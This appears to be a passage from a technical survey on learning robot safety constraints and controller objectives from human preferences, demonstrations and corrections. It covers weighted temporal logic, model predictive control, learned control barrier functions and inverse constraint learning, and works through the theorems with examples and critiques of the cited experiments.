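In the stop-sign rule with the yes-or-no signals, a lawful run's score depends only on where and when the car stops. If two cars stop at the same moment, one 5 m before the line and the other 1 m before it, the first scores five times as much as the second for every choice of weights. Someone who likes the car to pull right up to the line therefore cannot teach the system this preference, even though it is lawful. Harsh braking also does not affect the score unless it changes where or when the car stops.

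The designer can fix this by adding requirements that ordinary lawful runs already satisfy. If the rule also requires d ≤ 10 m while the car stands still, the score can be the smaller of w₁d and w₂(10 − d). With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, the car scores 9 at 1 m and 5 at 5 m, so the closer stop wins. The simulator study similarly added generous limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) to its crossing rule, solely to provide more terms to weight.

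Even without such dominance, some rankings may be impossible to produce with any choice of weights. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider the rule "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four runs with (x, y) equal to (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and varying it from very small to very large produces just six of the 24 possible rankings. (The paper gives seven, but two pairs of runs swap places at the same ratio.) For example, no weights put the first and last runs in the top two places.

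Writing the same rule twice and joining the copies with "or" does not change which runs are lawful, but it gives each copy its own weights, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. An engineer who wants to capture people's preferences therefore has to consider how to write the rule as well as what it requires. Karagulle and colleagues give a computer test for whether a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of runs. A positive answer is conclusive, but a negative one may be wrong.

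### From ranking runs to producing them

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) also generates new behaviour from the learned formula, and it replaces the random search for weights with an exact one. Exact search is difficult because the weights multiply one another and the scores. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums and the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes every part of the formula whose score has the opposite sign to the total, since such parts can never decide the result.

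In their test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, then reach a third, and always avoid a square obstacle. The researchers made up preferences for five pairs of paths instead of asking people, learned the weights, and computed the path with the highest weighted score. Reversing one of the five preferences produced a different path, and reversing all five produced another. The formula checks the robot's position only once per time step. *Safe Preference Learning*, the group's project page, also lists a 2024 paper on designing controllers from several kinds of human feedback.

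### Learning what a controller aims for

Model predictive control offers a more direct way to separate taste from safety. At each step, the controller uses a model of the machine to plan N steps ahead. It picks the plan with the lowest value of an objective, a formula that might penalise slow progress or large forces, among all plans that meet fixed constraints. It carries out the first command and then plans again:

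minimise σ(plan) subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), (xₖ, uₖ) ∈ Z for every step k, and x_N ∈ X_N.

Here f is the model, Z is the set of allowed combinations of state and command, and X_N is the set in which the plan must end.

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learn only the controller's objective function, σ. They use the Bradley–Terry model with −σ as the utility, so fitting σ to a set of comparisons is an ordinary classification problem. The controller then uses the fitted σ directly as its objective.

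They tested this on a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest by pushing on the outer two. They simulated the user with a formula so they could measure how well the controller met the user's preferences. With randomly chosen objectives, the average penalty under this formula was 83% higher than for a controller that knew the formula. Learning from 20 comparisons reduced the excess to 36%, and learning from 1,000 reduced it to 1.3%.

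Another simulated user preferred runs that settled quickly and considered forces only to break ties. For this test, the researchers removed the force limit of 1. After 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time fell from 10 steps to 8, and the average peak force rose from 0.52 to 2.38. When the user ignored forces, the controller settled in 5 steps with an average peak of 6.38. The controller had learned from the comparisons to use forces far above the earlier limit, and only a constraint would have prevented this.

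The later paper *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions by choosing pairs for which the current model's predictions are uncertain and which differ from each other and from earlier pairs. On the same masses, 40 comparisons gave about as good a controller as 300 had. The simulated user preferred the new controller from 101 of 200 starting positions. The count of 40 leaves out a choice made in each of the 20 rounds, when the algorithm fitted two objectives and kept the one with the better measured settling times. A real user would have to make that choice as well.

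*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* applies the idea to a simulated car. It tunes five weights in the car planner's objective, which penalise speeding up, braking, cornering forces and two kinds of jerk. Before the passenger compares any drives, the algorithm tries 100 settings in simulation and scores them by how closely the resulting speeds match those of a range of human drivers. This saved 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives. The passenger was also simulated, using one driver's data, and the paper offers no safety proof.

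### When the constraints survive a new objective

Leaving the constraints in the optimisation does not by itself keep the machine safe. Each plan meets them for N steps, but at a later step there may be no plan left that does. Suppose a robot drives at 3 m/s, can brake at 3 m/s², and plans 0.3 seconds ahead. It needs 1.5 m to stop, so at 1 m from a wall it can no longer avoid a collision. Yet it can still plan to continue at full speed, because the plan covers only 0.9 m and ends before the crash. In this design, replacing an objective that penalises speed with one learned from impatient users can cause a crash, because the new objective might not slow the robot in time.

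The final set X_N prevents this if every state in it satisfies the constraints and has an allowed command that keeps the machine in the set. Suppose the controller has a plan that meets all the constraints and ends in X_N. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still allowed and leads to X_N. Adding one more command that keeps the machine there gives a plan of full length. So if a permitted plan exists at the start, one exists at every step, and this argument does not depend on σ.

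For the robot, X_N could be the set of states from which it can still stop, v²/6 ≤ h, where h is its clearance in metres. People's comparisons could then change the objective in any way without causing the robot to violate the constraints. The proof still requires an accurate model and software that always returns a permitted plan. If a complicated learned objective is slow to minimise, the controller can follow the rest of its previous plan instead.

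Krupa and colleagues include X_N in their general formulation but not in their simulations. El Hasnaouy and colleagues omit it for simplicity and note that a controller can do without it under certain conditions. Those conditions usually involve the objective, so a designer would have to check them again after learning. The experiments don't test this because they limit only the forces, and a plan within those limits always exists.

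The final set ensures only that the constraints are met. Krupa and colleagues point out that with a general learned objective, their controller may not be stable, meaning it may never settle at its target.

### What users cannot say

These designs prevent people's feedback from changing the safety rule, whether that feedback is mistaken or justified. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m away from people. Someone who finds this too close can prefer runs that stay 1 m away, and the learned objective will tend to keep the robot at that distance. The proof still guarantees only 0.5 m, and the robot may come that close whenever another part of the objective outweighs the preference. Someone who finds 0.5 m too far, perhaps because the robot has to hand them things, cannot reduce the required distance.

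Weighted logic can't fit an answer that favours a rule-breaking run. The search for weights counts that pair as unmatched and fits the others, just as it would if the participant had pressed the wrong button. This didn't come up in the driving studies because participants compared only lawful runs. The simulator study required a distance of at least 2 m from the pedestrian, so its participants' answers show which lawful approaches they preferred but give no evidence on whether 2 m was the right limit.

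## Can a provably safe barrier be learned from demonstrations?

In the methods described so far, an engineer writes down the function h, and people's data change only the filter's settings or the nominal controller's objective. But finding h is often the hardest part of building a filter. Even for a pendulum, the natural choice of h did not work until Alan and colleagues tilted the ellipse.

Recordings of a skilled driver or pilot could help because they pair many safe states with commands that kept the machine safe. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) computes h from such recordings and proves that the result is a valid CBF under certain conditions.

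The method needs an accurate model of the machine and a geometric safe set S, which the engineer specifies in advance. S contains every state that meets the safety requirement at that moment, such as all states in which two aircraft are far enough apart. A collision may already be unavoidable from some of these states, so the method searches for a smaller safe set C inside S.

### Three requirements on h

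Each demonstration provides pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of a state and the expert's command in that state. The method draws a ball of radius ε around each state. Together, the balls form the region D that the demonstrations cover, and the engineer makes ε small enough to keep D inside S.

A thin layer N surrounds D. The computer places sample points zⱼ in this layer so that every point of N lies within a distance ε̄ of one of them. These samples need no commands, so no expert has to go there. The computer then looks for a function h that meets three requirements:

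- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_s at the expert states, except those close to the layer.
- h(zⱼ) ≤ −γ_u at the samples in the layer.
- m(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≥ γ_d at all the expert states.

The designer chooses the three γ values, which are positive margins. The quantity m(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) is the amount by which the command u satisfies the barrier condition at x.

The first requirement leaves out states near the layer because h must rise from −γ_u to γ_s. If the slope of h never exceeds L_h, this rise takes a distance of at least (γ_s + γ_u)/L_h. The third requirement works because a CBF needs only one suitable command at each state, and the expert has already supplied one.

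**Theorem.** Let L_h be a bound on the slope of h near the samples, and L_m a bound on how fast m(x, uᵢ) changes with x near xᵢ. Suppose that h meets the three requirements and that

ε̄ < γ_u/L_h, ε ≤ γ_s/L_h and ε ≤ γ_d/L_m.

Let C be the set of states in D and N with h(x) ≥ 0, and let D₀ be the union of the balls around the expert states in the first requirement. Then D₀ ⊆ C ⊂ D ⊆ S, and h is a valid CBF on D.

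**Proof.** Any point z in the layer lies within ε̄ of a sample, so h(z) ≤ −γ_u + L_h ε̄ < 0. No point of the layer is therefore in C, which leaves C inside D. The same argument with the signs reversed gives h(x) ≥ γ_s − L_h ε ≥ 0 throughout D₀. Finally, any x in D lies within ε of some expert state xᵢ, so m(x, uᵢ) ≥ γ_d − L_m ε ≥ 0. The expert's command uᵢ therefore satisfies the barrier condition at x as well. ∎

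The learned safe set C contains the core of the region that the experts covered and lies within that region. At every state in the region, some command satisfies the barrier condition. The filter can choose a different command from the expert's. If C is closed and bounded and the filter's command is Lipschitz continuous, C is forward invariant.

The slopes L_h and L_m are unknown until h is found, so Robey and colleagues solve the problem with provisional margins, measure the slopes, and adjust the margins if a condition fails.

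### Thirteen points for the wall robot

The theorem is easy to check for the robot that can change speed instantly. Suppose an operator tries to keep it 1.5 m from the wall. The recording contains 11 clearances c, from 0.5 m to 2.5 m in steps of 0.2 m, and at each one the operator commands a speed v = 0.4(c − 1.5) towards the wall. S is the set of all clearances c ≥ 0.

With ε = 0.1 m, the recording covers clearances from 0.4 m to 2.6 m. If the layer extends 0.2 m beyond each end, one sample in the middle of each part of the layer, at 0.3 m and 2.7 m, gives ε̄ = 0.1 m. One candidate barrier is h(c) = 1 − (c − 1.5)², with α = 1.

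| Requirement | Smallest margin at a sample | Largest change within 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| h is negative in the layer | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| h is positive from 0.7 m to 2.3 m | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The operator's command satisfies the barrier condition | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Each margin is larger than the possible change, so 11 recorded states and two artificial ones prove that h is a CBF. The filter keeps the robot between 0.5 m and 2.5 m from the wall.

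The operator's behaviour at the ends of this range matters most. At 0.5 m the operator backs away at 0.4 m/s, which makes m equal to 0.8. If the operator had still been moving forward at 0.1 m/s, m would have been −0.2 and this h would have failed. Robey and colleagues therefore advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger, which a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane does not show.

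### What the demonstrations decide

The wall robot's filter forbids some harmless behaviour. It stops the robot from retreating beyond 2.5 m, where it is in no danger, and from coming closer than 0.5 m, which S allows. The operator may have avoided these places because they seemed risky or because the task didn't require going there. The method doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so the filter keeps the robot within the part of S that the demonstrations covered. Demonstrations can therefore make the filter stricter than the engineer's requirement, but not looser.

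This can correct an engineer's oversight. If the engineer forgot to account for a glass door when defining S, but the experts always steered around it, the door lies outside D and the learned filter keeps the robot away from it. The filter also keeps the robot out of an empty corner that the experts had no reason to enter.

Robey and colleagues offer a way to remove some of the needless restrictions. A robot 3 m from the wall can reach it only by passing through C, where the filter takes over, so the engineer can leave out the unsafe sample on the far side. This doesn't help on the near side, where the robot could reach the wall without entering C.

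The method fixes α before computing h, but α could still be raised afterwards based on people's comparisons. A larger α keeps C invariant, but as with the pendulum, the system may no longer be guaranteed to return to C from some states outside it. Lowering α requires checking the barrier condition again inside C.

### What Robey and colleagues verified

The first example is a system with two state variables, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁ and the same equation for x₂. In S, both variables are at most 1. The expert was a controller that already had a CBF filter, so the example used no human data. The controller followed three circles with radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, and made short runs towards them from inside and outside.

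Robey and colleagues built h as a weighted sum of 200 random cosine waves. The weights enter the three requirements linearly, so finding them is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. The sample spacings were ε = 0.0167 and ε̄ = 0.0333, and the margins were γ_s = 0.1, γ_u = 0.3 and γ_d = 0.01. When they checked the conditions, all of them held. The learned safe set was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It excludes the origin, even though the system can rest there safely with no command.

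The check has two small gaps. It used the slope at each sample, but the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere within the sample spacing. The samples also seem slightly too sparse. The circles are 0.033 apart and have 80 samples each, so some points between them are about 0.021 from the nearest sample, more than the stated 0.0167. A strict proof would need to use the larger distance and a bound on how quickly the slope changes. The paper derives such a bound for functions of this type.

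The filter also guided the system back to the ring from starting points well outside D. The theorem doesn't cover those starts, so this is only an observation.

In the second example, two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state consisted of each aircraft's position and heading, six variables in all. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of a controller with a hand-derived CBF. The other came from people playing a web game in which one player steered both aircraft, so that set can't be used to learn how two pilots would share the duty to avoid a collision.

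For this example, h was a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons. The training program penalized each violation of the three requirements but did not enforce them. Robey and colleagues then started the aircraft facing each other at various positions from which the nominal controller alone would have made them collide. The filters learned from both data sets kept them apart every time, though at a greater distance than the hand-derived filter did.

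S can't be forward invariant, although Robey and colleagues say that these runs experimentally validate its invariance. If the aircraft are exactly 0.5 units apart and facing each other, they must come closer, because they can't turn instantly or fly slower than 0.1. The runs show that the learned filters worked from the starting points tested. The paper verifies the theorem's conditions for the first example but not for this one.

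### How many samples a proof needs

The difference between the two examples comes largely from the number of state variables. The samples have to cover D in every direction, so the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For a region one unit wide in each direction, a grid with a spacing of 0.0167, or 1/60 of a unit, has 60² = 3,600 points in two dimensions and 60⁶, or about 47 billion, in six.

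Recording the expert's state and command 20 times a second yields 3,600 samples in three minutes, but 47 billion would take 74 years, even if the expert never visited the same place twice. Each of the 400 aircraft runs would have to contribute about 117 million states to reach that total.

Robey and colleagues point out that demonstrations concentrate on useful behaviour, so the samples have a smaller region to cover. Halving the region's width in all six dimensions cuts the number of samples to 729 million, which would still take 14 months to record. Choosing better variables can help more. For example, whether two aircraft are about to collide depends only on three numbers, which describe their relative position and relative heading. A grid in three dimensions has 216,000 points, which would take three hours to record.

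Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) keeps the three requirements but replaces the Lipschitz conditions with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the margins from errors on held-out samples. The guarantee then covers a large share of states with high probability, instead of every state. In simulations of a simple vehicle with 1,000 samples, 98.8% of runs were safe, compared with 90.5% when the margins were fixed in advance. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margins did slightly better, at 99.7% against 99.4%. But even if most states in a set meet the requirements, the set may not be invariant, because a machine can leave through the few that don't.

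### Imperfect models and camera images

The first theorem assumes that the model is exact and that the filter knows the true state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, remove both assumptions by building robustness margins into the learning. Suppose that the engineer's model f̂ and ĝ is wrong by at most Δ_f and Δ_g, and that the estimated state x̂ is wrong by at most Δ_x. Some allowed command u then has to satisfy

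∇h(x̂)·(f̂(x̂) + ĝ(x̂)u) + αh(x̂) − ‖∇h(x̂)‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) − Δ_x(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ 0,

where L₁ and L₂ bound how fast the preceding terms change with the state. As in the combined theorem for known h, one part of the margin is fixed and another grows with the size of the command. If a continuous controller always satisfies this inequality, it keeps the true state in C.

Learning h from camera images requires demonstrations that cover the possible images as well as the states. If images change by at most L_Y per unit of distance between states, every possible image lies within L_Y(ε + Δ_x) of one the expert recorded. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not Δ_x, so if the camera's position estimates are too inaccurate, no amount of driving data will meet the theorem's conditions.

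Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the filter had to keep a car in its lane. They described the car by its speed, its distance from the lane's reference path, its heading error and one variable from the speed controller. This description needs fewer samples than one based on the car's position on the map. The expert was a conventional steering controller that knew the car's exact state.

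The algorithm relabels the outermost expert states as unsafe instead of sampling a layer outside the demonstrations. In this experiment, it relabeled 40% of the expert states. Many states where the expert had driven safely were therefore labeled unsafe, which makes the learned safe set smaller.

One version of the filter received the exact state, and one of its runs on a course not used in training ended in a collision. The theorem rules out collisions from any start in C, so either the car started outside C or a condition of the theorem failed. A second version estimated the distance from the reference path with a camera but received the other three variables exactly. It matched the expert's performance less closely than the first version did.

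The experiment relies on numbers that nobody proved to be upper bounds. Lindemann and colleagues estimated the model errors at 0.1, allowed 0.1 for the camera error, and set the Lipschitz allowances to 1. They acknowledge that satisfying all the conditions may be impossible in practice. Although the theorem is stronger than the one for exact models, the experiment shows how the filter performs but does not prove that it is safe.

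### Inferring what the expert avoids

Some dangers are hard to write down as a set S. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating. Inverse constraint learning infers the forbidden states from demonstrations and knowledge of the expert's goal. For example, if the quickest route crosses a patch of ground and the expert keeps driving around it, the patch is probably forbidden.

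Such algorithms usually start with no constraint and compute the best behaviour for the task. They then train a classifier to separate the states this behaviour visits from those the expert visits, and treat the first group as forbidden. They repeat these steps until the computed behaviour resembles the expert's.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this procedure finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the true failure set, such as the location of a tree. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. At 3 m/s, the wall robot needs 1.5 m to stop, so it is in the tube once it is less than 1.5 m from the wall. A competent driver stays out of the whole tube, so the demonstrations can't show which part of it is the failure set.

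An expert who never fails also never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to failure. Conversely, staying out of the tube prevents failure, because the tube includes every failure. This proves that the best behaviour is the same whichever set the expert is trying to avoid.

The second step looks at the classifier. For each state s, an ideal classifier gives the score

log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)),

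where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the unconstrained learner and the expert visit s. The learner visits every state sometimes, so the score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the infinite scores mark out the tube.

That last condition is hard to meet. Any safe state that no expert visited would also get an infinite score, which is the same problem as the empty corner in Robey and colleagues' method. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks make the condition more realistic, because different starts and goals take the experts through more states.

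Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each. One car could change its speed and direction much faster than the other. The learned regions resembled the tubes from a reachability calculation, and the less agile car had the larger one. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They think the frequent use of agile machines in earlier studies created the impression that the method recovers the failure set.

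### A filter from the inferred constraint

For a filter on the same machine, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because the states outside it form the largest possible safe set. Yang and Sibai use this to train a neural network as the barrier. Their method doesn't need S, only the demonstrations, a model of the machine and the nominal controller the expert would have followed if there had been no danger.

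The method first infers the constraint. It then simulates the nominal controller without a filter, uses the inferred constraint to label the visited states as safe or unsafe, and trains h on these labels. Yang and Sibai compared the resulting barrier with Lindemann and colleagues' method and with a barrier trained on the true labels. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or another failure, then the share that reached the goal.

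| Simulated task | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0%, 10% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 86% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5%, 95% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car passing an obstacle | 69%, 6% | 1.8%, 98% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadcopter avoiding the ground | 75%, 0% | 17%, 77% | 1.5%, 98% |

The inferred labels worked almost as well as the true ones in the first three tasks. But the quadcopter, which has six state variables, crashed more than ten times as often with inferred labels as with true ones. This was partly because training searched a coarse grid of commands to save time. Without this shortcut, the crash rate fell to 9.3%.

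Lindemann and colleagues' method had less information because it does not use the nominal controller. In the pendulum task, it also wrongly classified some states near the upright position as the edge of the data and therefore labeled them unsafe.

Yang and Sibai's method has no safety proof. Qadri and colleagues' theorem describes an ideal algorithm with complete coverage, and nothing checks whether the trained network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. The results also depend strongly on the threshold score at which the method calls a state unsafe. Yang and Sibai used thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in different tasks and suggest choosing the one that works best on validation data. If that is judged by collisions, choosing the threshold requires knowing what counts as a collision, which is some of the knowledge the method is supposed to infer.

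Experts can also depart from the nominal controller for reasons other than safety. If a driver takes a detour to enjoy the view, the method may learn that the direct route is dangerous. Yang and Sibai expect such departures to make the filter more conservative.

### Reuse on another machine

An engineer could learn the failure set once and use it on several robots, because the wall is in the same place for all of them. But the tube depends on the robot. For example, if the demonstrations come from a wall robot that brakes at 3 m/s², the learned constraint would require at least 1.5 m of clearance at 3 m/s.

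A robot that can brake at 6 m/s² stops from that speed in 0.75 m. With the learned constraint, it would still keep 1.5 m away, which is safe but too cautious. A robot that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² needs 3 m to stop. If its filter uses the edge of the learned tube as the edge of the safe set, the robot can reach states from which a collision is unavoidable.

The weaker robot can still use the constraint if its planner treats the learned tube as an obstacle and calculates from its own model when to start braking. For the wall robot, this gives exactly the required 3 m. Under Qadri and colleagues' own assumptions, transferring a constraint in this way from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one doesn't cause excess caution, although they suggest it does. The less agile machine is doomed in every state where the more agile one is, so it loses nothing by avoiding those states.

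One proposal is to collect demonstrations on several machines and keep only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For robots that can brake at 1.5, 3 and 6 m/s², this leaves the backward reachable tube of the robot with the strongest brakes. The result is therefore only as close to the true failure set as the most agile machine allows. The distance an expert keeps from danger also depends on the machine's brakes, not only on the expert's caution.

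### Learning from positions alone

All these methods of learning a barrier use a model of the machine, and those of Robey, Lindemann and their colleagues also need the expert's commands. Often a recording shows only where the expert went. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn from positions alone. In adversarial imitation learning, a learner tries to move like the expert while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell their movements apart. Vishwakarma and colleagues give the discriminator the form of a barrier condition for discrete time steps,

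D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s),

where s and s′ are successive states. Training raises D for the expert's movements and lowers it for the learner's. This assumes that everything the expert did was safe and everything the learner did was unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves.

The researchers added the barrier to two existing methods: GAIL, which trains a network that outputs commands directly, and MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. They tested both on a small car in a motion-capture room. The expert's demonstrations came from a room without obstacles, but the learner met obstacles during training in simulation, and its input included a map of occupied cells. The researchers ran each version 20 times, five times in each of four arrangements of obstacles.

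| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 | 0 |
| GAIL with the barrier | 0 | 1 |
| MPAIL | 6 | 0 |
| MPAIL with the barrier | 0 | 13 |

The barrier clearly made both GAIL and MPAIL safer, and with MPAIL the car also completed the task in most runs. Twenty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. In simulation, the barrier reduced the collision rate to zero, from 20.5% for GAIL and 12.3% for MPAIL. A third method, AIRL, had no collisions even without the barrier.

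The method doesn't guarantee safety because it uses the barrier condition as a reward. The planner sums D over its whole plan, so a good value later can outweigh a violation now, and no filter blocks the command that causes the violation. Engineers could use the learned h in a filter, but they would first have to show that every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the barrier condition. The recordings contain no commands, so they can't supply that evidence the way Robey and colleagues' recordings do.

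## Can people correct a robot's idea of what is safe while it runs?

To teach a barrier by demonstration, an expert has to show the robot every relevant danger before it starts work. Correcting a running robot is easier, because the person only has to react when something looks wrong. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to learn a safety constraint from directional corrections, which the person gives by pressing a key for "left" or "up" or by pushing the robot's arm. The paper also gives a proof that the number of corrections is limited. One step of the proof is wrong, but a theorem from 2026 repairs it.

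### What one correction reveals

The robot uses model predictive control, with a constraint that it has to learn. A plan counts as safe if h_θ(plan) ≥ 0, where

h_θ = ψ₀ + θ₁ψ₁ + … + θ_rψ_r.

The engineer chooses the features ψ, which are numbers calculated from the plan, and a box of possible values for the weights θ. With its current weights, the robot picks the plan that minimises

B(plan, θ) = J(plan) − γ ln h_θ(plan).

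J is the plan's task cost, and γ > 0 sets the strength of the safety term. B grows without limit as h_θ approaches zero, which keeps the plan inside the current constraint.

Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about a correction a. On average, it points in a direction that lowers B for the person's own weights θ_H. It also comes while the plan is still safe by the person's standard, so h_θ is positive at θ_H. The first assumption means that a·∇B ≤ 0 at θ_H, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the commands. Multiplying by h_θ gives

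h_θ (a·∇J) ≤ γ a·∇h_θ.

Both sides of this inequality are linear in θ, so the weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. Doubling the strength of a correction doubles both sides of the inequality, so the boundary stays the same. The boundary always passes through the robot's current weights, because the current plan minimises B for those weights and the slope of B at that plan is zero. The robot discards the weights that violate the inequality, together with any that would make the current plan unsafe, and picks new weights from the middle of what remains.

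Suppose the wall robot has to learn how much clearance a bystander wants, and the engineer knows only that the distance is between 0 and 2 m. Let h_θ be the robot's clearance after the next step minus θ, and let J penalise any departure from the nominal speed. The correction "faster" then means the right value is at most θ, while "slower" means it is at least θ but less than the clearance after the next step.

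Suppose the bystander wants θ = 0.6 m. The robot first tries 1 m, and the bystander says "faster", which shrinks the range of possible values to 0–1 m. The robot then tries 0.5 m. When its next step would take it to 0.8 m from the wall, the bystander says "slower", which leaves 0.5–0.8 m. Each correction removes at least half of the remaining range.

### How many corrections can it take?

When there are several weights, Xie and colleagues choose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining region, and standard software can compute this centre quickly. Their proof relies on the claim that each cut removes at least 1/r of the region's volume.

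This claim is false for one weight, because it would mean that a single correction leaves nothing. It is also false for two weights. If the first correction cuts a square box along its diagonal, it leaves a triangle. The centre of the largest ellipse inside that triangle is a third of the way from any side to the opposite corner, and a cut through it parallel to that side can leave 5/9 of the area, which is more than half. Boyd's lecture slides, *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, give the same formula, but their own example of halving an interval contradicts it.

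The argument works if we measure the volume of the largest ellipsoid instead of the whole region. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, proves that a cut through the ellipsoid's centre reduces this volume to at most a fraction R_r of its old value, where R₁ = ½ and

R_r = ½ (r/(r − 1))^((r−1)/2) for r ≥ 2.

This is 0.707 for two weights and 0.781 for five, and it always stays below √e/2, or about 0.824. *A Spectral Proof of Khachiyan's Ellipsoid Conjecture* (Zhou, Zou and Liu, 2026) had established that bound two months earlier, with a proof found by an AI language model.

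The idea behind the earlier proof is easiest to follow when the new ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis lies along the line between the old and new centres. We rescale the space so that the old ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1. The new ellipsoid has semi-axes α, λ₂, …, λ_r, with α the shortest, so its volume relative to the ball is αλ₂⋯λ_r. It has to stay on one side of the old centre, so its centre is at least α away. We assume the distance is exactly α.

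An intermediate ellipsoid with semi-axes √(α + α²/4), √λ₂, …, √λ_r also fits in the region before the cut. The ball was the largest ellipsoid there, and this implies that the semi-axes of any other add up to at most r:

√(α + α²/4) + √λ₂ + … + √λ_r ≤ r.

Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, it follows that

αλ₂⋯λ_r ≤ α exp(2 − 2√(α + α²/4)).

The right-hand side is at most 0.845 for every α. Zhou and colleagues repeat the construction once to reach 0.824 and extend the argument to centres in any direction.

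The limit on corrections follows from this. Suppose the person accepts any weights within a distance ρ of θ_H, and the box extends a distance s on each side of its centre. The largest ellipsoid is at first a ball of radius s. If the assumptions hold for all the acceptable weights, no correction cuts into their ball of radius ρ, so the largest ellipsoid can never be smaller than that ball. After N corrections, R_r^N s^r ≥ ρ^r, and therefore

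N ≤ r ln(s/ρ) / ln(1/R_r).

For a fixed ratio s/ρ, this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The limit in the original paper grows roughly with the square of that number.

### The pendulum and the two-link arm

Xie and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright while keeping 0.6 × angle + angular speed at or below 3. The robot had to learn the weights 0.6 and 1 to within ρ = 0.02, starting from a range of −6 to 2 for each.

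Their formula for the limit is

ln(τρ²/V) / ln(1 − 1/r),

where V = 64 is the area of the box and τ = π is the area of a disc of radius 1. They report a limit of 17.28, which is the result without π. With π, the formula gives 15.6. But the formula depends on the false claim about volume, so neither number is a valid limit. Zhou's theorem gives 2 ln 200 / ln √2 = 30.6, so the robot needs at most 30 corrections.

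A computer with access to the true constraint supplied the corrections. Over 50 runs, the method needed 11.76 ± 2.14 corrections. Picking weights at random from the remaining region, instead of using its centre, took 11.88 ± 3.50, so the choice of centre matters more for the proof than for the average number of corrections.

Gradient matching, which also uses the strength of each correction, needed 240 ± 121 corrections. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of using only directions. The researchers ran gradient matching with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.02, which usually moves each weight by at most about 0.02 per update. If it started from the same weights of −2, it would need about 150 corrections just to bring the second weight to 1, and its best run took more than 160.

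The second test was a simulated two-link arm that had to reach through a narrow corridor, with five weights to learn. Learning them took 25 to 30 corrections. The valid limit is 54, while the original formula gives 69.

### Tests with people

Fifteen students, 13 men and two women, then corrected robots in two simulated games and one physical task. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a gate, but its controller lacked the gate's exact position. In the second, a robot arm had to pass its gripper through a narrow slot. Participants gave corrections with a keyboard and played each game ten times. A trial failed if it needed more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up.

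In the physical task, a Franka robot arm had to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour water into the sink on the way. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it, and the nozzle stayed sealed until they were satisfied. Each participant had five trials of up to 15 corrections.

| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Gripper through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
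| Pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 ± 3.3 |

People without special training can therefore teach a robot a useful constraint in a few minutes. Both games had 20 weights, and the proven limit for finding them to within a tenth of the box's half-width is 223 corrections. The participants needed far fewer because many different sets of weights get a drone through a gate.

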